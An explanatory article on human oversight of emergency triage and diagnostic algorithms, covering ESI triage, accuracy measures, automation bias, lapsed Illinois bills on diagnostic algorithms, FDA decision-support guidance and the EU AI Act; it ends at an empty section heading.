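# Human oversight of diagnostic and triage algorithms in emergency care

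## What do diagnostic and triage algorithms do in emergency care?

Emergency services use software to rank patients by urgency, warn of dangerous illness, interpret test results and suggest diagnoses. A diagnostic algorithm is software that uses patient data to suggest or assign a diagnosis, or to estimate the risk of a condition. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, on arrival at hospital or during an emergency call. Most of the software now in use is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians a recommendation or warning and leaves the decision to them. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement that lets a person understand, check, reject or stop an algorithm's output.

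Crowding creates much of the pressure to adopt these tools. Americans make more than 145 million visits to emergency departments a year, and *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes demand as far above supply. Adoption is uneven. Harden's *AI in Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that US departments use AI for voice-to-text notes, image analysis and monitoring of vital signs, generally to support clinicians. The Otago Daily Times reports in *'Faster and more efficient': AI scribe tool being used in emergency departments* (2026) that every emergency department in New Zealand now has access to a tool that records consultations and drafts the notes. This tool does not diagnose patients. Triage software is less established, and *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025) found systems at every stage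 from pilot to live clinical use.

Bills in Illinois would have let hospitals use a diagnostic algorithm only if it was certified, was at least as accurate as other methods, and left patients another way to get a diagnosis. None of the bills appears to have become law. How well such conditions could protect patients depends on when the software is used in their care and who can still reject its output at that point.

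### From the emergency call to the ward

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is short of breath and has become confused, and her husband phones for an ambulance. In Copenhagen, as *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework* (2025) describes, a medical dispatcher would assess her symptoms, advise her husband and set the level of urgency, while a technical dispatcher sent the vehicle. Both have little information at this stage, which *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (2026) lists as the patient's age, the reported symptoms and a preset complaint category. The service uses this information to decide whether to send an advanced life support crew and which hospital to aim for.

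At this stage, software can classify the call. Researchers have concentrated on cardiac arrest, which dispatchers fail to recognize in up to 25% of first calls, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025). In a tool built on Copenhagen's emergency calls, one program turns the audio into text and a second uses the text to predict whether the patient is in arrest. The dispatcher receives no explanation for the prediction, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found only 18 studies published since 2021 and judged AI far from routine in ambulance services.

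At the hospital, a triage nurse takes over. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026), the nurse has three to five minutes to combine the complaint, vital signs and history. A triage model may show a suggested urgency level on the nurse's screen. The level affects the woman's place in the queue and largely determines whether she goes straight to a bed, waits, or goes to a fast-track area for minor cases. It therefore also affects how soon anyone orders the tests that later software needs.

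If she goes through quickly, staff take blood, record an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity) and order a chest X-ray and a CT scan of her head. Her confusion could be a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a sepsis warning system can recalculate her risk as results enter the record. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared one such product in May 2026. Its maker, Bayesian Health (2026), says it runs continuously and flags patients before any clinician suspects sepsis. *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that the Cleveland Clinic is among the early users and that the tool detects sepsis two to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods. The article is based on a news release from Johns Hopkins, where the tool originated.

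Other models analyze the ECG for signs of a heart attack. Imaging software may mark a suspected bleed on the head CT so that the radiologist opens that scan first, or flag pneumonia or a collapsed lung on the X-ray. Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf (2026), in *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine*, count emergency imaging among the most mature uses of AI in health care, because images are standardized and correspond to discrete findings. They caution that an algorithm may perform differently on scans taken during resuscitation or blurred by movement, as can happen when a confused patient will not lie still.

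Once results are in, a physician could give the notes to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts, and ask for a list of possible diagnoses. In some studies, GPT-4 has done well on past emergency cases. Ashiq and colleagues do not accept this as proof that such models are safe to use autonomously, because the models can invent findings, leave out important negative ones and handle uncertainty badly. They see the models as useful in emergency departments mainly for text work, such as summaries, handovers and discharge instructions.

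The last decision is whether to admit her or send her home. Mount Sinai Health System in New York trained a model on more than 1 million past visits to forecast admission, then compared its forecasts with those of over 500 triage nurses across seven hospitals and nearly 50,000 visits. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* that the model was accurate by itself and that adding the nurses' predictions did not significantly improve its forecasts. An early forecast helps the hospital find a bed, but the physician still decides whether the woman needs one.

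### The Emergency Severity Index

Most triage software in the United States has to fit a scale that nurses already use, the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the ESI.

| Level | Who belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
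| 1 | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention | Cardiac arrest |
| 2 | High risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress | Chest pain that suggests a heart attack |
| 3 | Stable, likely to need two or more kinds of resource | Stomach pain that calls for blood tests and a CT scan |
| 4 | Stable, likely to need one kind | Ankle injury that calls for an X-ray |
| 5 | Stable, likely to need none | Repeat prescription |

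The nurse takes the questions in order and counts resources only after ruling out levels 1 and 2. The invented patient's new confusion is enough for level 2. The nurse counts resources by type, so three different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Before settling on level 3, 4 or 5, the nurse looks at the vital signs again. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation under 92% is a reason to reconsider the level. Unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI sets no maximum wait to see a physician.

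Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, as when the confused woman is assigned level 4 and sent to the waiting room. Overtriage is the opposite error, as when a patient with a sprained ankle is assigned level 2 and takes the bed she needed. Both errors are common enough that software could help. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time, and others that found undertriage of older patients and of minority patients of all ages.

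### How a triage model reaches a recommendation

Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer, describe a system that three US emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. It is a good example of the usual sequence.

1. The nurse records what is available on arrival: age, sex, how the patient came in, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, chief complaint and active medical problems.
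2. The model turns these inputs into three probabilities. One is for critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care. The others are for emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department and for admission to hospital.
3. The software compares the probabilities with thresholds. A high enough risk of critical care or surgery produces a suggestion of level 1 or 2; otherwise the probability of admission sorts the patient into level 3, 4 or 5.
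4. Within seconds the nurse sees the suggested level and a short explanation in ordinary language. The explanation rests on Shapley values, a method that gives each input a share of the credit for the prediction.
5. The nurse accepts the level or enters a different one.

The third step depends on a threshold that somebody chose before the woman arrived. Suppose the model puts her risk of critical care at 12%. The screen shows level 2 if the threshold for that level is 8%, but level 3 or below if it is 15%. The choice of threshold determines how many false alarms the department will tolerate to avoid one missed case. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) projects that, in its scenarios, AI-assisted triage would mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, and 45 to 120 more patients whom staff escalate needlessly.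 These projections rest on assumed thresholds, and no hospital has observed such results.

The second step also has a weakness, because a patient's urgency can differ from their outcome. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (2026) states that triage is not intended to predict patient outcomes, but this kind of model uses predicted outcomes. There is a good reason to use them, since a model trained on past triage levels would also learn the nurses' past undertriage. However, a patient with a severe allergic reaction belongs in level 1 and needs adrenaline at once, but may go home the same day. The record of that visit shows no intensive care, operation or admission, so a model trained on those three outcomes has little information to identify the case as urgent. The nurse's freedom to enter another level matters most for patients like this one.

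### What the accuracy figures mean

Studies of these tools often use three measures, and a randomized trial of a cardiac-arrest alert, reviewed by Lee and colleagues, provides an example of each. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test flags. The alert flagged 85.0% of cardiac arrests. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test does not flag. The alert left 97.4% of calls about other problems unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of a tool's alerts that are correct, which was 17.8% in this trial.

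The low third figure follows from the rarity of cardiac arrest. Writing prevalence for the share of all calls that concern an arrest,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The trial's figures fit a rate of roughly 66 cardiac arrests per 10,000 calls. The alert catches 56 of those 66. It also goes off in 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, causing about 258 false alarms. Of the 314 total alerts, 56 are correct, or 17.8%.

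The same arithmetic applies to sepsis. Neri Cohen of Bayesian Health puts its prevalence at 2 to 4% among acute-care patients and at 20 to 40% among those whom a clinician already suspects of having it. If a test had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 79% of its alerts would be correct at a prevalence of 30%, but about 22% would be correct at 3%. Detecting sepsis reliably is therefore much harder for a warning system that screens everybody than for a blood test that a physician orders on suspicion. A hospital cannot tell from a seller's sensitivity figure alone how many alerts will be false.

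These measures also do not describe how well the clinician and the tool perform together. In the cardiac-arrest trial, dispatchers who received alerts recognized 93.1% of arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Who checks the output, and when

In the triage system above, a clinician confirms every output, because no level takes effect until the nurse enters one. With a sepsis monitor, clinicians respond only to alerts, and nobody reviews the patients it doesn't flag. A hospital can also have a committee audit results afterwards, for instance by comparing several months of suggested levels with patient outcomes. One department may well use all three arrangements at once.

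Confirming each triage level, responding to alerts, and auditing past cases catch different mistakes. A nurse who confirms each level can correct a wrong one while the patient is still at the desk, but has to do so within minutes, for every patient on the shift. Staff who respond only to alerts see the false alarms but not the missed cases. Lee and colleagues summarize an error analysis of one cardiac-arrest tool in service, which found that missed cases often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or a language barrier. A dispatcher on such a call hears the same misleading account that the software analyzed, and gets no alert as a reason to doubt it. An audit can find patterns that no single clinician would notice, such as undertriage of older patients or a drop in accuracy after a protocol change, but too late to help the patients in the sample. Audits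 also depend on records, which is why Lee and colleagues want dispatch services to document the tool's outputs, any overrides, and the final decisions.

Two habits weaken these checks. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, despite evidence against it. For example, a nurse might enter the suggested level 4 for a patient who is grey and sweating, or a physician might see blood pressure falling but wait because no sepsis alert has appeared. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after many have been false or useless. About four in five of the cardiac-arrest alerts were false, so a dispatcher who stopped taking them seriously would be right most of the time.

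An override is a clinician's decision, right or wrong, to reject an algorithm's recommendation or dismiss its alert. A nurse who moves a grey, sweating patient from a suggested level 4 to level 2 has overridden the software, and so has a nurse who moves a patient from 2 to 3 because there are no beds. The Emergency Nurses Association calls such downgrades dangerous but not uncommon, and says that colleagues sometimes press triage nurses to make them. The two decisions look much alike in a log of overrides. A high override rate may mean that clinicians are catching bad advice or that they are rejecting good advice, and a low rate is just as ambiguous. Reviewers can only tell which is happening by comparing the decisions with the patients' actual condition.

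### What is particular to emergency care

Triage nurses must judge urgency quickly, with incomplete information and a heavy workload, while deciding whether to rely on the algorithm or override it. They also remain accountable for the final decision (*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, 2026). Clinicians elsewhere in a hospital can often reconsider a doubtful result the next day or ask a colleague, but in triage a five-minute check may take longer than the whole assessment.

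The missing information also affects the software. Ashiq and colleagues write that emergency physicians routinely face early illness with vague symptoms, few prior records, language barriers, intoxication, and altered mental status. If nobody can name the woman's past illnesses, the model's entry for active medical problems may be blank or years out of date. The nurse lacks the same history but can at least see how ill the woman looks.

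Crowding adds to both problems. Before the triage system was introduced, half of all patients in the three departments that Levin and colleagues studied stayed longer than 311 minutes. A patient's condition can change during a stay that long, so the triage level assigned in the first few minutes may no longer fit unless someone reassesses the patient.

A patient who is unconscious, intoxicated or confused cannot correct a wrong entry in the record, say that the pain has moved, or ask for a physician's opinion instead of the software's. The woman's husband could do some of that for her if he came in the ambulance.

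## What conditions did the Illinois bills set for a diagnostic algorithm?

HB5115, *An Act concerning health*, would have given Illinois patients a right to a diagnosis without software. Representative Daniel Didech filed the bill in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2024, but it never became law. Most of it repeated three earlier bills by Representative Mary E. Flowers, which also failed. Didech's version added a procedure for certifying algorithms and for withdrawing certification from biased ones.

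### Four bills that lapsed

| Bill | Sponsor | Filed | Furthest stage | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB3662 | Mary E. Flowers | February 15, 2019 | Human Services Committee | January 13, 2021 |
| HB0069 | Mary E. Flowers, later with LaToya Greenwood | January 13, 2021 | Human Services Committee | January 10, 2023 |
| HB1002 | Mary E. Flowers | December 19, 2022 | Appropriations-Health and Human Services Committee | January 7, 2025 |
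| HB5115 | Daniel Didech | February 8, 2024 | Rules Committee | January 7, 2025 |

All four bills lapsed when the House adjourned sine die, meaning for the last time in its two-year term. A sponsor must then file a new bill, and Flowers filed her second version the day the first lapsed.

None of the bills came close to passing, and none of their status records lists a vote. The House Rules Committee assigns bills to other committees and takes back those that stall. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3662* (2019) shows that the bill was in the Human Services Committee in 2019 and again in 2020, and returned to Rules both times. HB0069 was also sent back to Rules in March 2021, and Greenwood signed on ten days later, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 69* (2021). The House extended the committee deadline for HB1002 to May 19, 2023, then sent the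 bill back to Rules on that date (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for HB 1002*, 2022). The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 5115* (2024) shows that Didech's bill never left the Rules Committee.

Neither sponsor gave reasons in the bills, which have no findings or statement of purpose. Didech's additions deal entirely with bias and discrimination, so he was presumably concerned about both.

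No bill in the 2025–2026 session appears to revive the three conditions. The closest in subject is *HB4804*, which Representative Bob Morgan filed in February 2026 to regulate how registered nurses use AI. The bill would prohibit triage, admission, discharge and transfer decisions from relying solely on AI and would require a nurse to review them. The House returned it to the Rules Committee on March 27, 2026, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 4804* (2026). A parallel Senate bill, *SB3702* (2026), went in February to a subcommittee on AI and social media.

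Other bills from that session cover narrower uses. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2259* (2025) would regulate messages to patients written by generative AI, but exempt those that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. Its *SB2993* (2026) would forbid physicians to let AI prescribe unless they keep full control of the prescription. These proposals rely on a clinician to check the software, whereas Flowers and Didech relied on a certificate, a comparison of accuracy, and the patient's consent.

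### What a hospital would have had to confirm

Under HB5115, a hospital would have had to confirm three things before using any diagnostic algorithm to diagnose a patient:

1. The state's Department of Public Health and its Department of Innovation and Technology have both certified the algorithm.
2. The algorithm has proved at least as accurate as other diagnostic means.
3. The algorithm is not the only method of diagnosis available to the patient.

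The bill inserts this wording into two laws, one for the University of Illinois Hospital and one for state-licensed hospitals. Neither law covers independent emergency call centers, so software that analyzes their calls for signs of cardiac arrest would not have needed a certificate.

The second condition requires "as or more accurate diagnostic results than other diagnostic means", but the bill does not specify which means, or whether the algorithm has to match one or all of them. They could include a physician working alone, a laboratory test, or a rival program. Suppose that software reads an ECG for signs of a heart attack more accurately than the physician on duty, but less accurately than a blood test whose result takes an hour. The software would meet the condition if compared with the physician but not if compared with the blood test, even though its main value is that it gives an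 answer sooner.

The bill also does not specify who must test the algorithm, on which patients, or whether accuracy means catching more cases or raising fewer false alarms. Because the hospital has to confirm the result, each hospital would probably have answered these questions for itself, and two hospitals could have reached opposite conclusions about the same product.

The third condition requires only that another method of diagnosis be available. A hospital could meet it by having a physician on duty who is able to make the diagnosis, even if that physician never sees the patient. The bill also sets no time limit. If the software can assess a head CT at 3 a.m. and the radiologist arrives at 7, a hospital could argue that another method is available, even though a patient with a brain bleed may need a diagnosis sooner. The wording also seems to allow a second algorithm as the other method.

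### How certification would have worked

Flowers's bills required a certificate but did not explain how an algorithm would get one. *HB0069* (2021) and *HB1002* (2023) are identical except for section numbers, and *HB3662* has the same synopsis and three conditions. Didech kept those conditions and the patient's rights, and added the following procedure.

1. The algorithm's proprietor regularly evaluates it for bias and discrimination against groups that the Illinois Human Rights Act protects. That law covers race, sex, age and disability, among other characteristics.
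2. The proprietor reports its findings to both departments every year.
3. Within three months of receiving a report, the departments review it. They may also have a third party investigate further.
4. If the departments find that the algorithm has perpetuated bias and discrimination, the proprietor has three months from the finding to correct the problem to their satisfaction.
5. If the proprietor fails to do so, the departments must revoke the certificate until it does.

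Under this schedule, a biased algorithm could remain certified and in use for about 18 months after the fault appeared. Suppose a proprietor reports every January 1, and an update on January 2 makes a triage tool worse at recognizing serious illness in older patients. The proprietor might not report the problem until the following January. The departments would then have until April to review the report, and if they made a finding then, the proprietor would have until July to correct the tool. A third-party investigation could extend this further, because the second three-month period starts only with the finding. The bill gives the departments no power to suspend a certificate in the meantime.

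The departments would also have depended heavily on the proprietor's own testing. A proprietor that looked only at overall results could miss a problem in a small group of patients, and HB5115 requires no test that would reveal it. The bill also doesn't provide a way for nurses, physicians or patients to report errors to the departments. A hospital that built its own model, as Mount Sinai did to forecast admissions, would presumably be the proprietor and report on itself.

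The bill's only requirements for certification concern bias. A certificate would therefore not have guaranteed that the algorithm was accurate, that it worked in the hospital that bought it, or that anyone had rechecked it after an update. The departments might have added such requirements, but the bill does not require them to. It also does not mention federal clearance, so a product that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared would still have needed the state's certificate.

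The bill also does not explain how a new product would get its first certificate, since certification requires regular evaluations and yearly reports that such a product would not yet have. It sets no deadline for the departments to decide on an application and no transition period for software that hospitals already use. If the law had taken effect before the departments were ready, hospitals might have had to switch off tools that their staff depended on.

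### The patient's rights

HB5115 would also have amended a third law, the Medical Patient Rights Act, to give patients the right to know when a diagnostic algorithm will be used to diagnose them. The algorithm could be used only if the patient had been offered a diagnosis without it and had consented to its use. These rights were not limited to hospitals, so they could have extended to places the three conditions did not cover, such as a physician's office.

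Under HB5115, consent adds to the third condition because patients would have to be told about the alternative before the software ran. Otherwise, a hospital could have another method available without mentioning it, and patients can't ask for an alternative they have never heard of. However, the bill does not require anyone to explain the consequences of refusing. A patient who refuses the software may wait longer or get a less accurate diagnosis, and would need to know that to make a sensible choice.

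The bill does not specify whether consent must be written, or whether one signature at registration could cover every algorithm used during the visit. A general form would save time, but the patient would be agreeing to tools before anyone had decided to use them. Asking about each algorithm separately would tell the patient more but would be much harder to manage in a crowded department.

### No duty to review the output

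HB5115 does not contain the words "physician", "nurse" or "clinician". The hospital must confirm the three conditions, the proprietor must test and report, the departments must review the reports, and the patient must consent. The bill does not require anyone to read the algorithm's output, compare it with the patient's condition, or approve it before treatment starts. A hospital could therefore comply with the bill even if no physician had checked the diagnosis, though other laws, including those on who may practice medicine, might well prevent this.

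HB4804 takes nearly the opposite approach, treating all AI output as advisory and forbidding nurses to rely on it without an independent review. The nurse must record the reasons for accepting or rejecting each output and may refuse to use a tool when safety requires it, and the employer may not retaliate. Employers must also let nurses see the data and main factors behind a recommendation, which nurses could use to check it. These steps would take time, and a triage nurse with three to five minutes per patient would have to write a reason even when the suggested level was plainly right. The nurse might soon start entering the same phrase for everyone.

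### Four test cases

HB5115 does not define "diagnostic algorithm" or "diagnose", so it could be read narrowly, to cover only software that names a disease, or broadly, to cover any software that contributes to a diagnosis. Four situations from emergency care show how much the bill's effect depends on which reading is used, and on the fact that the bill does not mention emergencies.

The first is a sepsis monitor that runs in the background. A hospital could argue that the bill does not apply because the monitor only gives a warning and the physician makes the diagnosis. The monitor would then need neither a certificate nor a bias report. It is also reasonable to argue that the alert is itself a diagnosis, since it identifies a disease the patient may have.

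If the bill applies, the hospital must ask every patient for consent before monitoring them. Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day and 3% of them have sepsis. Staff would have to ask all 200 in order to monitor the six with sepsis, and at two minutes each the conversations would take almost seven hours. The hospital would also need a way to exclude anyone who refused. It is unclear what diagnosis without the monitor would mean for a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, because a physician can order a blood test only after something has raised that suspicion.

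A triage model that suggests level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index does not identify a disease, and the outcomes it predicts can have dozens of causes. The narrow reading fits such a model better, because the second condition requires accurate diagnostic results and an urgency level is not a diagnosis. The state's Nurse Practice Act supports this reading too. Nurses routinely assign triage levels, even though the Act's definition of registered nursing practice, which HB4804 reprints, excludes medical diagnosis.

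But if the triage model is exempt, so is some of the software for which bias reports would be most useful, such as a model that has learned to undertriage older or minority patients. HB4804 avoids this problem by listing triage separately from "risk scoring", which it also covers and defines as any score that ranks a patient's likelihood of events such as deterioration or death.

Software that reorders scans is harder to classify. Marking a suspected bleed on a head CT comes close to naming a disease, but the radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis. The third condition is easy to meet, but the accuracy condition is harder because the obvious comparison is with the radiologist, who may well be more accurate. A tool could fail that comparison and still save lives by bringing urgent scans forward. The practice it replaces, reading scans in order of arrival, is not a diagnostic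 method.

Consent also works badly for a shared queue. If a patient refuses, the software can leave her scan unanalyzed, but it will still move other patients' scans ahead of hers, so it still affects her wait. If she does have a bleed, refusing could delay the diagnosis.

The last case is an unconscious patient who arrives alone. The bill requires the patient's consent, with no exception for emergencies and no provision for a relative to decide. Defining "diagnostic algorithm" would not solve this problem. Read literally, the bill would bar a hospital from using a covered algorithm on anyone who cannot respond, including a patient in cardiac arrest. Staff could still diagnose the patient by other means. A court might apply the general rules on emergency consent, but a hospital could not be sure of that in advance. The confused 71-year-old woman with sepsis symptoms would raise a similar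 problem, because she can speak but may not understand the question, and the bill gives her husband no authority to answer for her.

HB4804 partly avoids this problem by accepting consent from the patient or the patient's representative, though it requires consent only for AI that records or analyzes a clinical encounter. Similar wording would have let the husband consent, but it would not help a patient who arrives alone.

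### Objections from hospitals

No hospital or industry group seems to have commented publicly on HB5115, but hospitals have commented on later bills, and some of their objections would apply to it. In *Written Testimony*, Harris (2026) set out the position of the Illinois Health and Hospital Association, which represents more than 200 hospitals. She asked legislators to use common definitions across AI laws, build in regular reviews, and avoid restricting tools that already prevent harm.

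Harris's most relevant objection was to SB3601, which would make licensed professionals disclose each use of AI in dealing with a client. Electronic record systems already use AI to flag dangerous drug combinations, so a physician would have to explain this before entering a prescription. She saw little value in that for patients. On a broad reading, HB5115 would also have required the physician to offer an alternative and obtain consent.

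Harris made a related complaint that SB3702, the Senate bill on nurses, might be too prescriptive, though she called parts of it constructive. For tools that transcribe conversations, she preferred a simple notice to a consent requirement. She also wanted a closer look at the bill's limits on AI in direct patient care, since future systems might be able to do more. She warned that vague standards in SB2993, the prescribing bill, such as "full control and responsibility", could discourage clinicians from using helpful software.

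Hospitals would bear the cost of these rules, so their association has an interest in keeping them light. Harris's examples are also fairly low-stakes. Few patients would want a conversation about a drug-interaction warning or a transcription tool, but many more might want to know that software had suggested their diagnosis. Her point about vague wording is stronger, because under HB5115 a hospital would have had to guess whether its sepsis monitor needed a certificate and whether it could legally leave the monitor on for a patient who could not answer.

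## What does certification show about an algorithm?

The Illinois certificate would have depended only on evidence about bias. Makers of diagnostic software already face broader official checks. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. In the European Union, makers must comply with medical device law, the AI Act, or both. These checks mostly take place before a hospital starts using the product, so they provide little evidence of how well it will work on that hospital's patients.

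### When US law treats software as a device

Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device under federal law. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current reading of that exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria to be exempt:

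1. **Inputs:** It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment that measures the body.
2. **Medical information:** It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. **Recommendations:** It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
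4. **Independent review:** It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The rule on inputs excludes much of the software in the example of the confused 71-year-old woman. A program that checks her head CT for a bleed analyzes an image, and one that reads her ECG analyzes a pattern, so both are devices. Her vital signs are harder to classify because the FDA (2026) generally treats readings taken once, at a routine check, as medical information, but treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern. A triage model that uses one set of vital signs could therefore satisfy the rule, while a monitor that tracks the same measurements overnight could not.

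The rule on recommendations allows a list of possible diagnoses but not a specific diagnosis or instruction. But in January 2026 the FDA announced that it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that such software still does not satisfy the rule, and that the FDA could reverse this policy. The National Law Review adds that the agency has not explained how it will decide whether an option is the only appropriate one.

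The FDA's examples show that urgency can determine whether it enforces device requirements for software. It would not enforce them against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

### Time pressure and automation bias

The rule on independent review matters most in emergency care. According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the rule, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its recommendation. The agency also cites automation bias, which it considers stronger when action is urgent because the user has less time to weigh other information.

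On this reasoning, the FDA lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. It also lists a stroke triage algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke center, even though a radiologist has already read the scan. The FDA's examples don't include ordinary triage software, but a tool that suggests urgency levels would probably fail the same test, because a triage nurse has little time to review the basis for its suggestions. Its maker could still argue that sorting a queue is neither diagnosis nor treatment.

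Software can fail to qualify for the exemption even when there is enough time. The FDA also recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data they used, and which inputs are missing for the patient. One of its examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but the tool is still a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the makeup of the data or the variables behind each recommendation. A large language model that suggests diagnoses could fail to qualify for the same reason.

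The FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, and Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without asking for public comment. One change moved the discussion of time pressure and automation bias from the rule on recommendations to the rule on independent review. A corrected version issued on January 29 removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

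The revision makes little difference to emergency software, because the FDA's new leniency applies only to products that meet the other criteria, and an urgent alert still fails the rule on independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) similarly concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. The guidance is not binding, but it shows makers what the agency is likely to enforce.

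Software can be exempt from federal review because clinicians are able to check its output. The exemption depends on what the maker intends and discloses, and no one has to observe whether clinicians actually check.

### What FDA clearance establishes

Most devices that need FDA review before sale go through a process called 510(k). The maker must compare its product with a predicate, a device already legally on the market that has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, and the maker must show that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate. A new kind of product with no predicate can go through the De Novo process, in which the FDA weighs its risks and benefits directly. That product can then serve as the predicate for later ones.

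Clearance therefore shows that a product is comparable to an earlier one. Suppose an existing tool flags 88% of bleeds on a set of stored head CTs and a new tool flags 87% on a similar set. The FDA might well accept the two as equivalent. The result would be useful evidence that the new tool can recognize bleeds, but it would not show that radiologists find more of them when they use it, or that patients recover better. In principle, accuracy could also slip a little each time a new tool is compared with the previous one.

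After clearance, the maker needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved the change in advance. To get that approval, the maker submits a plan that describes the intended updates and how it will test each one. It can then make those updates without another submission. The value of such a plan depends on its tests, since a retrained model could do better overall but worse at a particular hospital.

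### The European route

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest product requirements on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify in two ways, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Article 6(1) covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients.

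The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories on May 19, 2026. Under them, software that ranks emergency department patients is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that software that also gives clinical guidance about individual patients is likely to be a medical device too, in which case its maker would have to comply with both laws. A sepsis monitor for patients already in treatment fits the triage category less clearly, but would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

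The Commission excludes tools that only transcribe emergency calls from the high-risk category. But under the draft, an entire combined system is high-risk if any of its modules has a use listed in Annex III, so the transcription program in the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest tool would probably lose its exclusion.

Adding a clinician's review does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Osborne Clarke describes human oversight as a requirement for systems in that category. Under US law, by contrast, a clinician's opportunity to review the reasoning helps to exempt a product.

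Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. The maker assesses and reduces the product's risks, and documents this throughout development.
2. The maker, or an independent organization called a notified body, checks the product against the requirements.
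3. The maker declares that the product conforms and attaches the CE mark.
4. The maker registers the system in an EU database.

Who performs the second step depends on the product. The AI Act lets makers of emergency triage systems assess their own products, whereas EU medical device law requires assessment by a notified body for all but the lowest-risk devices. A tool that only orders the queue could therefore carry a CE mark without outside examination, while a similar tool that also advises on treatment would normally need a notified body's assessment.

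Makers also lack settled standards to test against. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, and a product that follows the published versions will be presumed to comply. In May 2026, three were available as drafts for public comment and most of the others were still in preparation.

A hospital can itself become responsible for the assessment. According to Data Protection Report, an organization takes on a provider's duties if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose or substantially modifies a high-risk system. An emergency department that set up a general chatbot to triage patients could therefore have to assess and document a system it did not build.

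The guidelines do not appear to be final. The original deadline for comments was June 23, 2026, but Osborne Clarke gives July 23, so the Commission presumably extended it. The requirements themselves do not apply yet either. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary that the Parliament has since updated. The new dates are:

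- **December 2, 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage. This is a delay of 16 months.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI in the products covered by Annex I, including medical devices. This is a delay of 12 months.

Device law already applies in the meantime, so a triage tool that qualifies as a medical device does not escape regulation until then.

### What the two routes test

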